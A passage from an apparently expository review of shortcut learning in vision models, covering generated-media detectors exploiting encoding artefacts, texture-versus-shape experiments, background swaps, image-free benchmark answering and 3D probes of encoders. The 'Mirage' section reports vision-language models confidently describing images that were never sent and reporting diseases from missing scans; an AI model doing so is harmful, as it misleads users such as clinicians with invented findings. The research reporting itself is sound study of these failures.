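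Stojnić and colleagues report that sensitivity to traces helps detect generated images. They used the ResNet-50 networks from their compression experiment to classify each picture as real or generated according to its single nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they report noticeably better results for networks trained with strong ties. But they followed an earlier study, and Grommelt and colleagues list its collection among the datasets with JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. Some of the advantage may therefore come from recognising JPEG compression.

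Saving all generated images in the same format may not remove every trace of processing either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the processing typical of each subject in its training data.

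### Detectors of generated video

Video files offer more shortcuts, because they also differ in length, frame rate and the way they store motion. The common H.264 format stores some frames whole (I-frames) and others mainly as changes from an earlier frame (P-frames) or from an earlier and a later one (B-frames). A program can count the three types without decoding the images.

Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, trained a simple classifier on only these counts. Its AUC on four benchmarks was 0.999, 0.997, 0.893 and 0.839. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were high because the real clips were longer than the generated ones and differed in frame rate and encoding.

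Re-encoding every clip with the same settings and comparing equal lengths brought one benchmark down to chance but left the other three at 0.61 to 0.63. The encoder still chose frame types according to each clip's content. Only fixing the pattern of frame types and requiring clips to be at least two seconds long removed the difference completely. Cakiroglu and colleagues' result makes it hard to accept the description of the dataset in *VidGuard-R1* (2025) as free of shortcuts. Its builders standardised bitrate, resolution, frame rate and the distribution of content, but clips can still differ after that kind of treatment.

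Detectors that analyse motion also appear to rely on biases in the data, though they seem less likely to depend on such details. Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026), in *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, found that generated clips in the usual test sets generally moved less from frame to frame than real ones. They report that all four motion-based detectors they tested fell to near-random performance on a dataset without this difference. (Cakiroglu and colleagues, describing the same study, put the number at three of the four.) Biases in how the detectors sampled and prepared frames also explained a substantial part of their published scores.

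One of these detectors, ReStraV, measures how straight a path a clip's embeddings follow from frame to frame. Cakiroglu and colleagues explain that it repeats frames when a clip has fewer than 12 frames per second or lasts less than two seconds. On the benchmark GenVidBench, the real clips ran at 30 frames per second and most generated ones at 8 to 10, so only generated clips contained repeats. Michels and colleagues had found that a single measure of repeated frames was nearly as accurate as ReStraV. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded all the clips at 8 frames per second, ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The same features could distinguish two collections of real video from each other with an AUC of 0.59.

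The amount of motion is probably not the only difference that detectors can use, though. Cakiroglu and colleagues matched real and generated clips for the amount of motion, and no detector's score changed by more than 0.016. In *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a detector that reads motion from the compressed file scored 0.90 on clips from the generator CogVideo and 0.91 after similar matching. It scored at or near chance on the most difficult generators even before matching. Such matching leaves other differences between the collections, so these results don't prove that the detectors had found a property of generated motion.

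Detectors that examine fine pixel patterns have held up better. Michels and colleagues found that a frequency-based detector remained strong on all their datasets. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested WaveRep, which looks for forensic traces in the pixels. Its final scores gave an AUC of 0.971 on GenVidBench and 0.970 on a second benchmark after identical re-encoding. Two of the five generators in the second benchmark had also supplied training data for WaveRep, so the similar results may overstate how well it handles new generators.

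Even WaveRep's false-positive rate depends on how real videos were stored. Cakiroglu and colleagues set its threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in its training benchmark. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged 24–27% of real YouTube clips stored in an older format, MPEG-4 Part 2, but at most 6% of the same clips after they were converted to H.264. Another version of the detector, built on WaveRep's internal features, flagged 81% or 100% of the real clips in a collection distributed at 3 frames per second, depending on which benchmark it was trained on.

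Quality can have a similar effect. *Real Data Lies* argues that detectors appear to succeed on new generators partly because the real videos in the test sets resemble those used in training. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tests several of these difficulties together on 10,000 videos. Some detectors failed on new generators and others on re-encoded videos, optical effects from cameras caused false alarms, and no detector design handled all of these conditions.

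An operator can bring false alarms back to about 5% by setting the detector's threshold using real videos from the collection where it will run. Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how this affects detection on new benchmarks. Using its final scores, WaveRep still caught 93% of generated clips, down from 95%, while ReStraV caught 22%, down from 39%.

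## Experiments that remove or swap visible cues

The compression experiments changed the image file but not the scene. Researchers can use the same method on visible cues, such as an object's outline, surface pattern or background. They change one cue, hold the others as constant as they can, and check whether the model's answer changes too. For example, if a classifier still answers "cup" after researchers replace the kitchen table under a cup with a lawn, its answer did not depend on the table.

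An experiment that removes or swaps a visible cue gives stronger evidence than a correlation, as long as it changes only the cue the researcher meant to change. Many disputes about these experiments are over whether other cues changed too.

### Filtering out fine detail

Jo and Bengio worked with two collections of tiny pictures, 32 pixels on a side: CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and SVHN, which has digits from house numbers. A Fourier transform F splits a whole picture x into wave patterns, much as JPEG does with each small block. A mask M then deletes some of the waves, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into a picture:

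x′ = F⁻¹( M · F(x) )

Jo and Bengio used two masks to remove some of the waves that make up each picture. One mask kept only the coarser waves, a little over a third of the total for CIFAR-10. The other deleted a random 10%, the same ones from every picture. Jo and Bengio claim that people can still recognise the objects, but they support this with example pictures rather than measured human scores. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version of CIFAR-10, the original and the two masked ones, and tested each trained network on all three.

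| Training pictures | Errors on originals | Errors on coarse-only pictures | Errors after random deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Coarse only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random deletions | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on coarse-only pictures got just 7.1% of them wrong, so the filter had left in nearly everything a network needs. The network trained on the originals depended on fine detail it could have done without. A 92-layer network had almost the same gaps, so extra depth did not help. On house numbers the effect was smaller, with the error rate rising from 1.9% to 8.3%.

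Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network any more about objects. They think the network only adapted to three sets of statistics, and that another filter would open a new gap. They may be right, but their hypothesis is hard to refute because they could explain any success the same way.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) examined two familiar visual cues, shape and texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. There was already some reason to suspect that texture was enough to classify ImageNet images. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the images, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

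When Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. This could mean that the networks needed texture, or only that they had not been trained on such images. To avoid this ambiguity, the group made pictures that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly. They then combined the objects and textures into 1,280 cue-conflict images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 classified as an Indian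 elephant.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither cue. The score counts only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The score excludes answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues also note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

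They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also transferred well to the original photographs, with 82.6% top-five accuracy, while a ResNet-50 trained on the originals reached only 16.4% on stylised pictures. The network limited to 9-pixel patches scored 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised pictures, which confirms that repainting had removed most of the useful local texture.

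The same architecture can therefore learn either strategy, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias came from the ImageNet data, not the network's design. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures, then further on ordinary ones, raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.1% to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised pictures classified distorted pictures more accurately than the one trained on ordinary pictures, for almost every distortion they tried except blur.

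### Suppressing one cue at a time

A model can follow one cue in every conflict without depending on that cue most. The best classifier for the cups and bowls discussed earlier followed the background whenever it disagreed with shape, so a conflict test would record a complete preference for background. But with the background blanked out, the same classifier would use shape, and its accuracy would drop only from 95% to 90%.

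Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this distinction between preference and reliance. They also find three faults in the original experiment:

- The "texture" in a cue-conflict image includes colours and small pieces of shape, such as the legs of a chair.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it.
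- People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides independent evidence for the fault concerning backgrounds. It reports that masking out the texture around the object substantially raised the shape-bias scores of 86 networks, even though the networks and the outlines were unchanged. The gain was about as large as the one that stylised training produces on the standard images.

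Burgert and colleagues removed cues separately instead of putting them in conflict, using 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task as the networks, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

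| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
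| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. In a separate analysis of ImageNet, this held for 88% of the 1,000 classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which people might also describe by their pattern.

The cues were not removed equally thoroughly, which weakens the comparison between them. By the group's own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would therefore lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that texture remains after filtering and that the methods leave artefacts.

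Even so, the shuffle result counts against a strong version of the texture claim. Each piece of the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to preserve patches of fur or elephant skin. A network that only tallied such textures should have kept most of its accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28%. Comparisons within one column of the table are also fairly safe, because the networks and people were tested on the same altered pictures. These comparisons indicate that the older networks depended far more than people did on the parts of an image being in their original arrangement. Better training removed much of this difference, and CLIP came closest to people.

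### Other kinds of image

Burgert and colleagues repeated the removals with ResNet-50 networks trained on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial and satellite pictures. The medical networks depended more on colour, except the one for chest X-rays, which are grey. Suppressing texture caused moderate losses for tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect for skin and retina pictures. The aerial and satellite networks lost the most from texture suppression and depended less on local shape than networks for ordinary photographs.

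These results make it harder to rank cues simply. In aerial images, surface texture largely distinguishes a wheat field from a housing estate. The texture is a property of the scene, as fur is of a real cat, so a model that uses it is doing the task. Texture becomes a shortcut only in cases such as a leopard-print rug.

### What survives of the texture claim

Newer measurements support Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the original scores were unreliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how well a model recognises either cue. A model that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that is right 80% and 20% of the time. So a model's shape bias can rise simply because it has become worse at texture.

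Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the scoring rule allows. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the standard cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With answers limited to a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias computed from these averages would be about 16% with all classes and 40% with the limited set. People also had trouble with the textures, and their agreement about them was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

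Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 pictures, half showing only shape and half only texture. For each cue, they average 1/r over the pictures, where r is the rank of the correct class in the model's full list of answers, so a correct first choice counts 1 and a correct second choice 1/2. Texture made up 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the older test. But the new test takes its shapes from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and its textures from ten others, such as strawberries. The near-even result partly reflects that selection, so 0.49 is not a fixed property of the network either.

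The new test also resolves a contradiction in results from the older one. On the older test, networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate when researchers varied the training of one architecture, but more accurate when they varied the architecture. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that the more accurate ones were better at recognising both shape and texture. It is therefore doubtful that making a network ignore texture will improve its vision. Burgert and colleagues likewise cite work suggesting that training on stylised images can improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape.

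Some of the original claim holds up. People and the convolutional networks of 2018 did respond very differently to the same pictures, and training data can change a network's strategy without changing its design. The claim that convolutional networks inherently prefer texture does not hold up, though Geirhos and colleagues had themselves attributed the preference to the training data. The original percentages also do not measure how much a network needs texture in ordinary photographs.

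### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are easier to isolate than textures because researchers can cut around an object. Jo and Bengio mention an early study that pasted computer-drawn objects into unlikely settings, such as a car floating at an angle over grass, to test whether recognition programs relied on the surroundings.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, systematically swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one set the new background came from a picture of the same class, and in another from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain the same unnatural cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the influence of the background rather than the damage done by pasting.

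Networks did worse when objects had mismatched backgrounds. They could also identify the class better than chance from the background alone. When the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, a network misclassified most of the objects it otherwise recognised. This worst-case test gives little indication of how often such combinations occur. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds, so their better performance on ordinary pictures had not come from greater use of this cue.

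People use backgrounds too. The trouble begins only when the background overrules a plainly visible object, as with the cow on the beach.

### Patterns that people cannot see

All these experiments began with a cue that the researchers could name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks can learn from cues that nobody can see. An adversarial example is a picture with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer, although people notice no difference. Their experiment went as follows:

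1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take each training picture, pick another class at random, and alter the pixels very slightly until the classifier gives that class. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, but the classifier now says "dog".
3. Label the picture "dog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

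To a person, nearly every label in the new training set is wrong. The network trained on it still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. It could not have learned this from the visible animals, because the labels were chosen without regard to them. In another version, the researchers relabeled each class as one particular other class, so that all cats were labeled "dog". A network that learned the visible shapes would then have called ordinary cats dogs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower than with random labels, but still well above chance.

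The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the changes added usable evidence for another class, which revises Jo and Bengio's explanation that adversarial changes destroy the superficial cues a network relies on.

The result does not identify the patterns. Some could be details of fur too fine for people to notice, which would make them real features of dogs. Others could be traces of compression or cameras. The result also shows only that a network can learn from such patterns alone. An ordinary network might use them a little or a lot alongside shape. But the result limits what any removal experiment can establish. If a network still succeeds after a researcher removes texture, colour and background, it may be using shape or something else that nobody thought to remove.

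### Withholding the image

With vision-language models, researchers can remove the whole image and ask only the question. Any score above chance must then come from the wording of the question, the answer options, or what the model had already learned.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about space and objects in videos of rooms. Over half of the counting questions have the answer "2", so a model that always answers "2" would get most of them right without being able to count. In CV-Bench, a similar test that uses single images, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involved them.

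To see whether a model would pick up such regularities, Brown and colleagues further trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model for video, on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7).

The model may have learned both to count chairs in a video and that "2" is a good guess, and on many questions both lead to the same answer. The test cannot tell the two apart, so the 1.6-point difference between the gains does not measure how much vision contributed. Brown and colleagues therefore removed 2,768 questions whose answers were easy to predict from statistics. On the rest, training added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, so the model had probably learned something visual as well. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the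 gap between the trained model's scores with and without video.

A model can succeed without pictures because the answers are guessable or because it already knows relevant facts, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and scored it on the rest, rotating until they had scored every question. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7, but its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. Its success there seems to come mostly from knowledge, which rebalancing the answers would not remove.

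### Answers about images that were never sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with the images removed. These models, which were among the strongest of late 2025 but have since been replaced by newer ones, kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

This figure is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, so it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would "keep" 71% of its accuracy. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of the benchmarks allow a rough correction. The last column below subtracts the accuracy expected from random guessing (25% for four options and 20% for five) from both accuracies before dividing.

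| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, above guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
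| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

With this correction, the models still keep between a quarter and somewhat over half of their performance. That is a serious flaw in tests of vision, though smaller than the headline suggests. Two of the rows also conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy without images was always higher than the accuracy gained by adding them.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, and on average the models confidently described the images more than 60% of the time instead of saying that they were missing. When asked to make diagnoses from missing scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce a plausible finding instead of an error message. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told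 that there was no image and asked to guess, so earlier studies that used this instruction may have underestimated how much of a test can be answered without a picture.

After training on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, but not on its images, a small text-only model scored higher on held-out questions than all the leading models. It also scored over ten points higher than radiologists on average, even though it could not read an X-ray.

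Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That low score exaggerates the problem. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions, so the filter also deletes many good questions. It keeps questions where every model chose a wrong answer based on misleading text, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The group warns against reading these scores as absolute measures.

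Answering correctly without an image also does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the answer alone cannot show whether the model used the image. It therefore compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image, and treats similar responses as a sign that the image went unused. But a model that does use an image of an ordinary kitchen might well describe the kitchen much as it would without the image.

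### A test built to exclude shortcuts

In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) tried to build a test without shortcuts, rather than remove them from an existing one. The question and its five answer options never change, so the text gives no clue to which picture the model has received. The pictures are computer-generated, maze-like patterns, so a model cannot rely on knowledge of familiar objects.

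The correct answer depends on topology, the properties of a figure that survive stretching and bending, such as its number of separate pieces or holes. Models can sometimes judge even shape from a local cue, since a small stretch of curved edge is enough to tell a circle from a square. But no small part of a tangled pattern shows whether its pieces connect, so a model has to use the whole pattern. The easiest pictures are only 29 by 29 cells.

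Zhou and colleagues tested seven models from mid-2025 or earlier on 300 of these, 100 for each of three correct answers. The other two of the five options were never correct. Choosing randomly among all five gives 20%, and always choosing the same one of the three gives 33.3%. The scores ranged from 12.0% for OpenAI's o3 to 33.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model distributed its answers in nearly the same way whichever type of picture it was shown. The image had almost no influence on the answer, so the models fail the second criterion (that the output changes when something relevant changes).

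Zhou and colleagues also report that the stronger reasoning models in each family did worse, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. Their data do not support this explanation well. If a model's answers are unrelated to the pictures, its score depends only on which letters it tends to choose. The o3 model was strongly biased toward option A, which was never correct, so it scored below chance even though it may have extracted as much information from the pictures as the other models.

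It is also unclear how far the failure extends beyond such patterns. They look nothing like photographs, and a model could fail on them for the same reason that early networks failed on line drawings. Zhou and colleagues reply, fairly, that natural pictures mix too many properties to test one alone, but this means their test cannot measure how well a model perceives the layout of a kitchen. The test also cannot identify the source of the failure. The encoder may have discarded the global structure or kept it in a form that the language model could not use, and only examining the encoder's output could show which happened.

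## Probing models for depth and three-dimensional structure

Researchers can probe an encoder's embeddings to check whether it has kept the layout of a picture. The probes described earlier recovered compression levels and camera makers. Probes trained on other targets can test whether the embeddings also contain the distance of each surface, the direction it faces, or the position of the camera.

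### How a depth probe works

Most encoders divide an image into small patches and produce an embedding for each patch. A simple depth probe then takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen encoder on photographs of rooms where a sensor has measured the distance to every pixel, and store the patch embeddings.
2. Fit a small readout that turns embeddings into distances. The simplest is linear, d = w·h + b, where h is a patch's embedding and the weights w and b are the same for every patch.
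3. Test the readout on photographs of rooms it has not seen.
4. Fit the same readout to something that should contain less information about the scene, such as the outputs of a network with random weights or just each patch's position in the picture, and compare the errors.

Step 4 is necessary because position alone can reveal a lot. If a camera at height c looks straight ahead over a level floor, a point on the floor that appears y pixels below the horizon is at distance

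Z = f c / y

With a focal length of 500 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the floor, a floor point 250 pixels below the horizon is 3 metres away. People tend to hold cameras at similar heights, so a readout could learn to convert a pixel's position into a distance without getting any information about the room from the encoder. On a robot with its camera 50 cm above the floor, the same pixel would show a point 1 metre away, but the readout would still predict 3 metres.

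The result also depends on how powerful the readout is. Depth estimators compute distance from pixels, so if the readout were a large depth estimator, even an embedding that merely copied the pixels would pass the test. A linear readout can compute little on its own, but it misses information that the encoder represents nonlinearly.

### Depth and surface orientation in image encoders

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, probed 26 trained models. They saw no reason to assume that an encoder represents geometry linearly or in a single layer, so they used a small convolutional network to read from several layers. They trained this network separately on images of rooms and photographs of single objects.

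The table shows the percentage of pixels the readout got right. A depth counts as right if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and an orientation if it is within 11.25 degrees. For objects, the depth scale runs only from the nearest point of the object to the farthest.

| Encoder | Trained on | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Orientation, rooms | Orientation, objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
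| DINOv2 | Images alone | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from captions | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| MiDaS | Depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt design | Matching captions | 78.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 31.3 |
| SigLIP | Matching captions | 63.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP, transformer design | Matching captions | 52.5 | 24.3 | 30.1 | 16.2 |

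El Banani and colleagues conclude that most of these encoders represent the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, and that contrastive vision-language models are the notable exception. But the two versions of CLIP both learned from the LAION collection of captioned images, and the ConvNeXt version scored about 26 points higher on room depth than the transformer version. Adding augmentation raised the ConvNeXt version's score to 82.1, level with Stable Diffusion. So learning from captions doesn't by itself prevent an encoder from representing depth. El Banani and colleagues could not explain why a transformer with CLIP's training does so badly.

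There are also reasons to be cautious about DINOv2's lead. Its developers selected its training images partly by their similarity to existing datasets, including NYUv2, the collection of rooms in this test. The object test used the same objects for fitting and testing, in different poses and surroundings, so a readout could have identified an object and used the shape it had learned for it. Embeddings from MiDaS, a model trained specifically to estimate depth, scored below DINOv2's on every measure, so a lower probe score evidently doesn't mean that a model can't estimate depth.

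Some of these depth estimates may reflect only what is typical of photographs. The depth maps from CLIP's transformer and from MAE, a self-supervised model that fills in hidden patches, were blurry and seemed to follow rough rules, such as treating floor pixels as close. These rules gave plausible results for rooms but not for objects, which appear in far more varied poses.

The study has no position-only baseline, but CLIP's transformer can serve as a rough substitute. Embeddings normally carry some information about a patch's position, so the readout could have used typical layouts with any of the encoders. It reached only 52% with CLIP, so typical layouts alone probably couldn't raise the score much above that, and most of the difference between 52% and DINOv2's 93% must come from what the photograph shows. DINOv2's maps also showed chair legs and a cow's ear, which no average layout would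 contain. Photographs of the same rooms taken from knee height would be a more direct test.

### Matching points across views

In another experiment, El Banani and colleagues compared patch embeddings directly, without a readout. They matched each patch in one photograph of an object to the patch with the most similar embedding in a second photograph, taken from a different direction. They kept the 1,000 matches in which the best candidate was furthest ahead of the runner-up, and checked whether both patches showed the same physical point. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for each encoder, using the layer group that worked best.

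| Encoder | View turned 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt design | 84.7 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 19.6 |
| CLIP, transformer design | 41.8 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 10.5 |

Some decline is inevitable, because a large turn leaves less of the surface visible in both pictures. But Stable Diffusion fell from the top of this table to nearly the bottom. In indoor scenes, no encoder got more than about 14% of matches right when the view turned by more than 60 degrees.

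When the viewpoint changed a lot, Stable Diffusion's embeddings matched chair legs to the wrong chair legs and seat corners to the wrong seat corners. They confused the left and right stabilisers of an aeroplane, but not the vertical one. The embeddings seem to combine the type of part with its place in the picture, as in "chair leg, on the right".

That combination works for most photographs because of how people take them. Animals usually face the camera, and a picture that shows two wheels of a car is usually a side view. El Banani and colleagues therefore warn against a popular test that asks a model to match named parts, such as ears or wheels, between pictures of different animals or cars. Models' scores on this test correlated more strongly with their scores on single-view depth than with their scores on matching points across large changes in viewpoint.

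They conclude that the encoders' representations are consistent between similar views but not in three dimensions. They allow that an encoder might hold a separate description for each view, as one theory of human shape perception proposes. Recording depth can also make matching worse, so poor matching doesn't prove that an encoder lacks three-dimensional information. Suppose a chair leg is 1 metre from one camera and 3 metres from another. An embedding that records distance from the camera, which improves its score on the depth probe, has to differ between the two photographs, and that difference lowers its matching score.

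### Video models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, probed for the geometry directly. They ran frozen video models on clips and passed the internal values for four frames to a shallow transformer, which had to produce three things:

- the position in space of every visible point, in one coordinate system for all four frames;
- a depth map for each frame;
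- the position and direction of the camera relative to the first frame.

The clips came from CO3Dv2, where a camera circles an object, and DL3DV, which has large, cluttered scenes. DINOv2 and Fast3R served as controls. DINOv2 processed each frame separately, so only the readout could combine information across frames. Fast3R was trained specifically for three-dimensional reconstruction, on data that included CO3Dv2 but not DL3DV.

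Errors in the table are in arbitrary units because the researchers rescaled every scene. Lower errors are better. The camera score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the estimated rotation and direction of movement are both close to the reference values.

| Model | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
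| Open-Sora 2.0 (video generator) | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Fast3R (3D control) | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| Aether (CogVideoX with further 3D training) | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| V-JEPA (self-supervised) | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| DINOv2 (frame by frame) | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

WAN2.1-14B came second to Fast3R on objects and beat it on scenes, despite being trained only on two-dimensional video. DINOv2 did reasonably well on depth within a frame but was much worse than every video model at placing points in a common space. Huang and colleagues conclude that exchanging information between frames is critical. The comparison supports this but does not prove it, because the models also differ in training data and size.

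Model size alone had no consistent effect. WAN's point error was 23% lower with 14 billion parameters than with 1.3 billion, but the larger version had also received additional high-quality data. CogVideoX did 2% worse with 5 billion parameters than with 2 billion. Aether's extra training, mostly on synthetic scenes from games and simulators, improved its results on large scenes but slightly worsened them on objects.

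The readout was fairly powerful and could compare frames by itself, so some of the measured performance may be due to it rather than to the models. Halving its width raised the point error on scenes by 25% for WAN, 12% for Fast3R, 8% for V-JEPA and 19% for DINOv2. The absolute figures therefore depend on the readout, but the ranking of these four models stayed the same.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the information was in the video model. Huang and colleagues trained VGGT, a large reconstruction network, on the same two datasets, first with its original, adjustable DINO features and then with frozen features from WAN. The point error on scenes was 2.751 with DINO and 1.034 with WAN. With WAN's features, the network typically did better when trained on less than a tenth of the data than the original did when trained on all of it. Changing the features would hardly have made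 such a difference if the reconstruction network had been inferring most of the three-dimensional structure itself.

The reference geometry came from a pretrained VGGT that had processed every frame of each clip. Strictly, the errors measure disagreement with another model, though that model received many more views than the probe did.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether matching points across views is a good substitute for this kind of probe. It worked roughly for comparing video generators, where models with lower matching errors also had lower point errors, but it was misleading for comparing different families of models. DINOv2 matched points very well but had the worst point error in the table, and the video generators matched points worse than other models with similar point errors.

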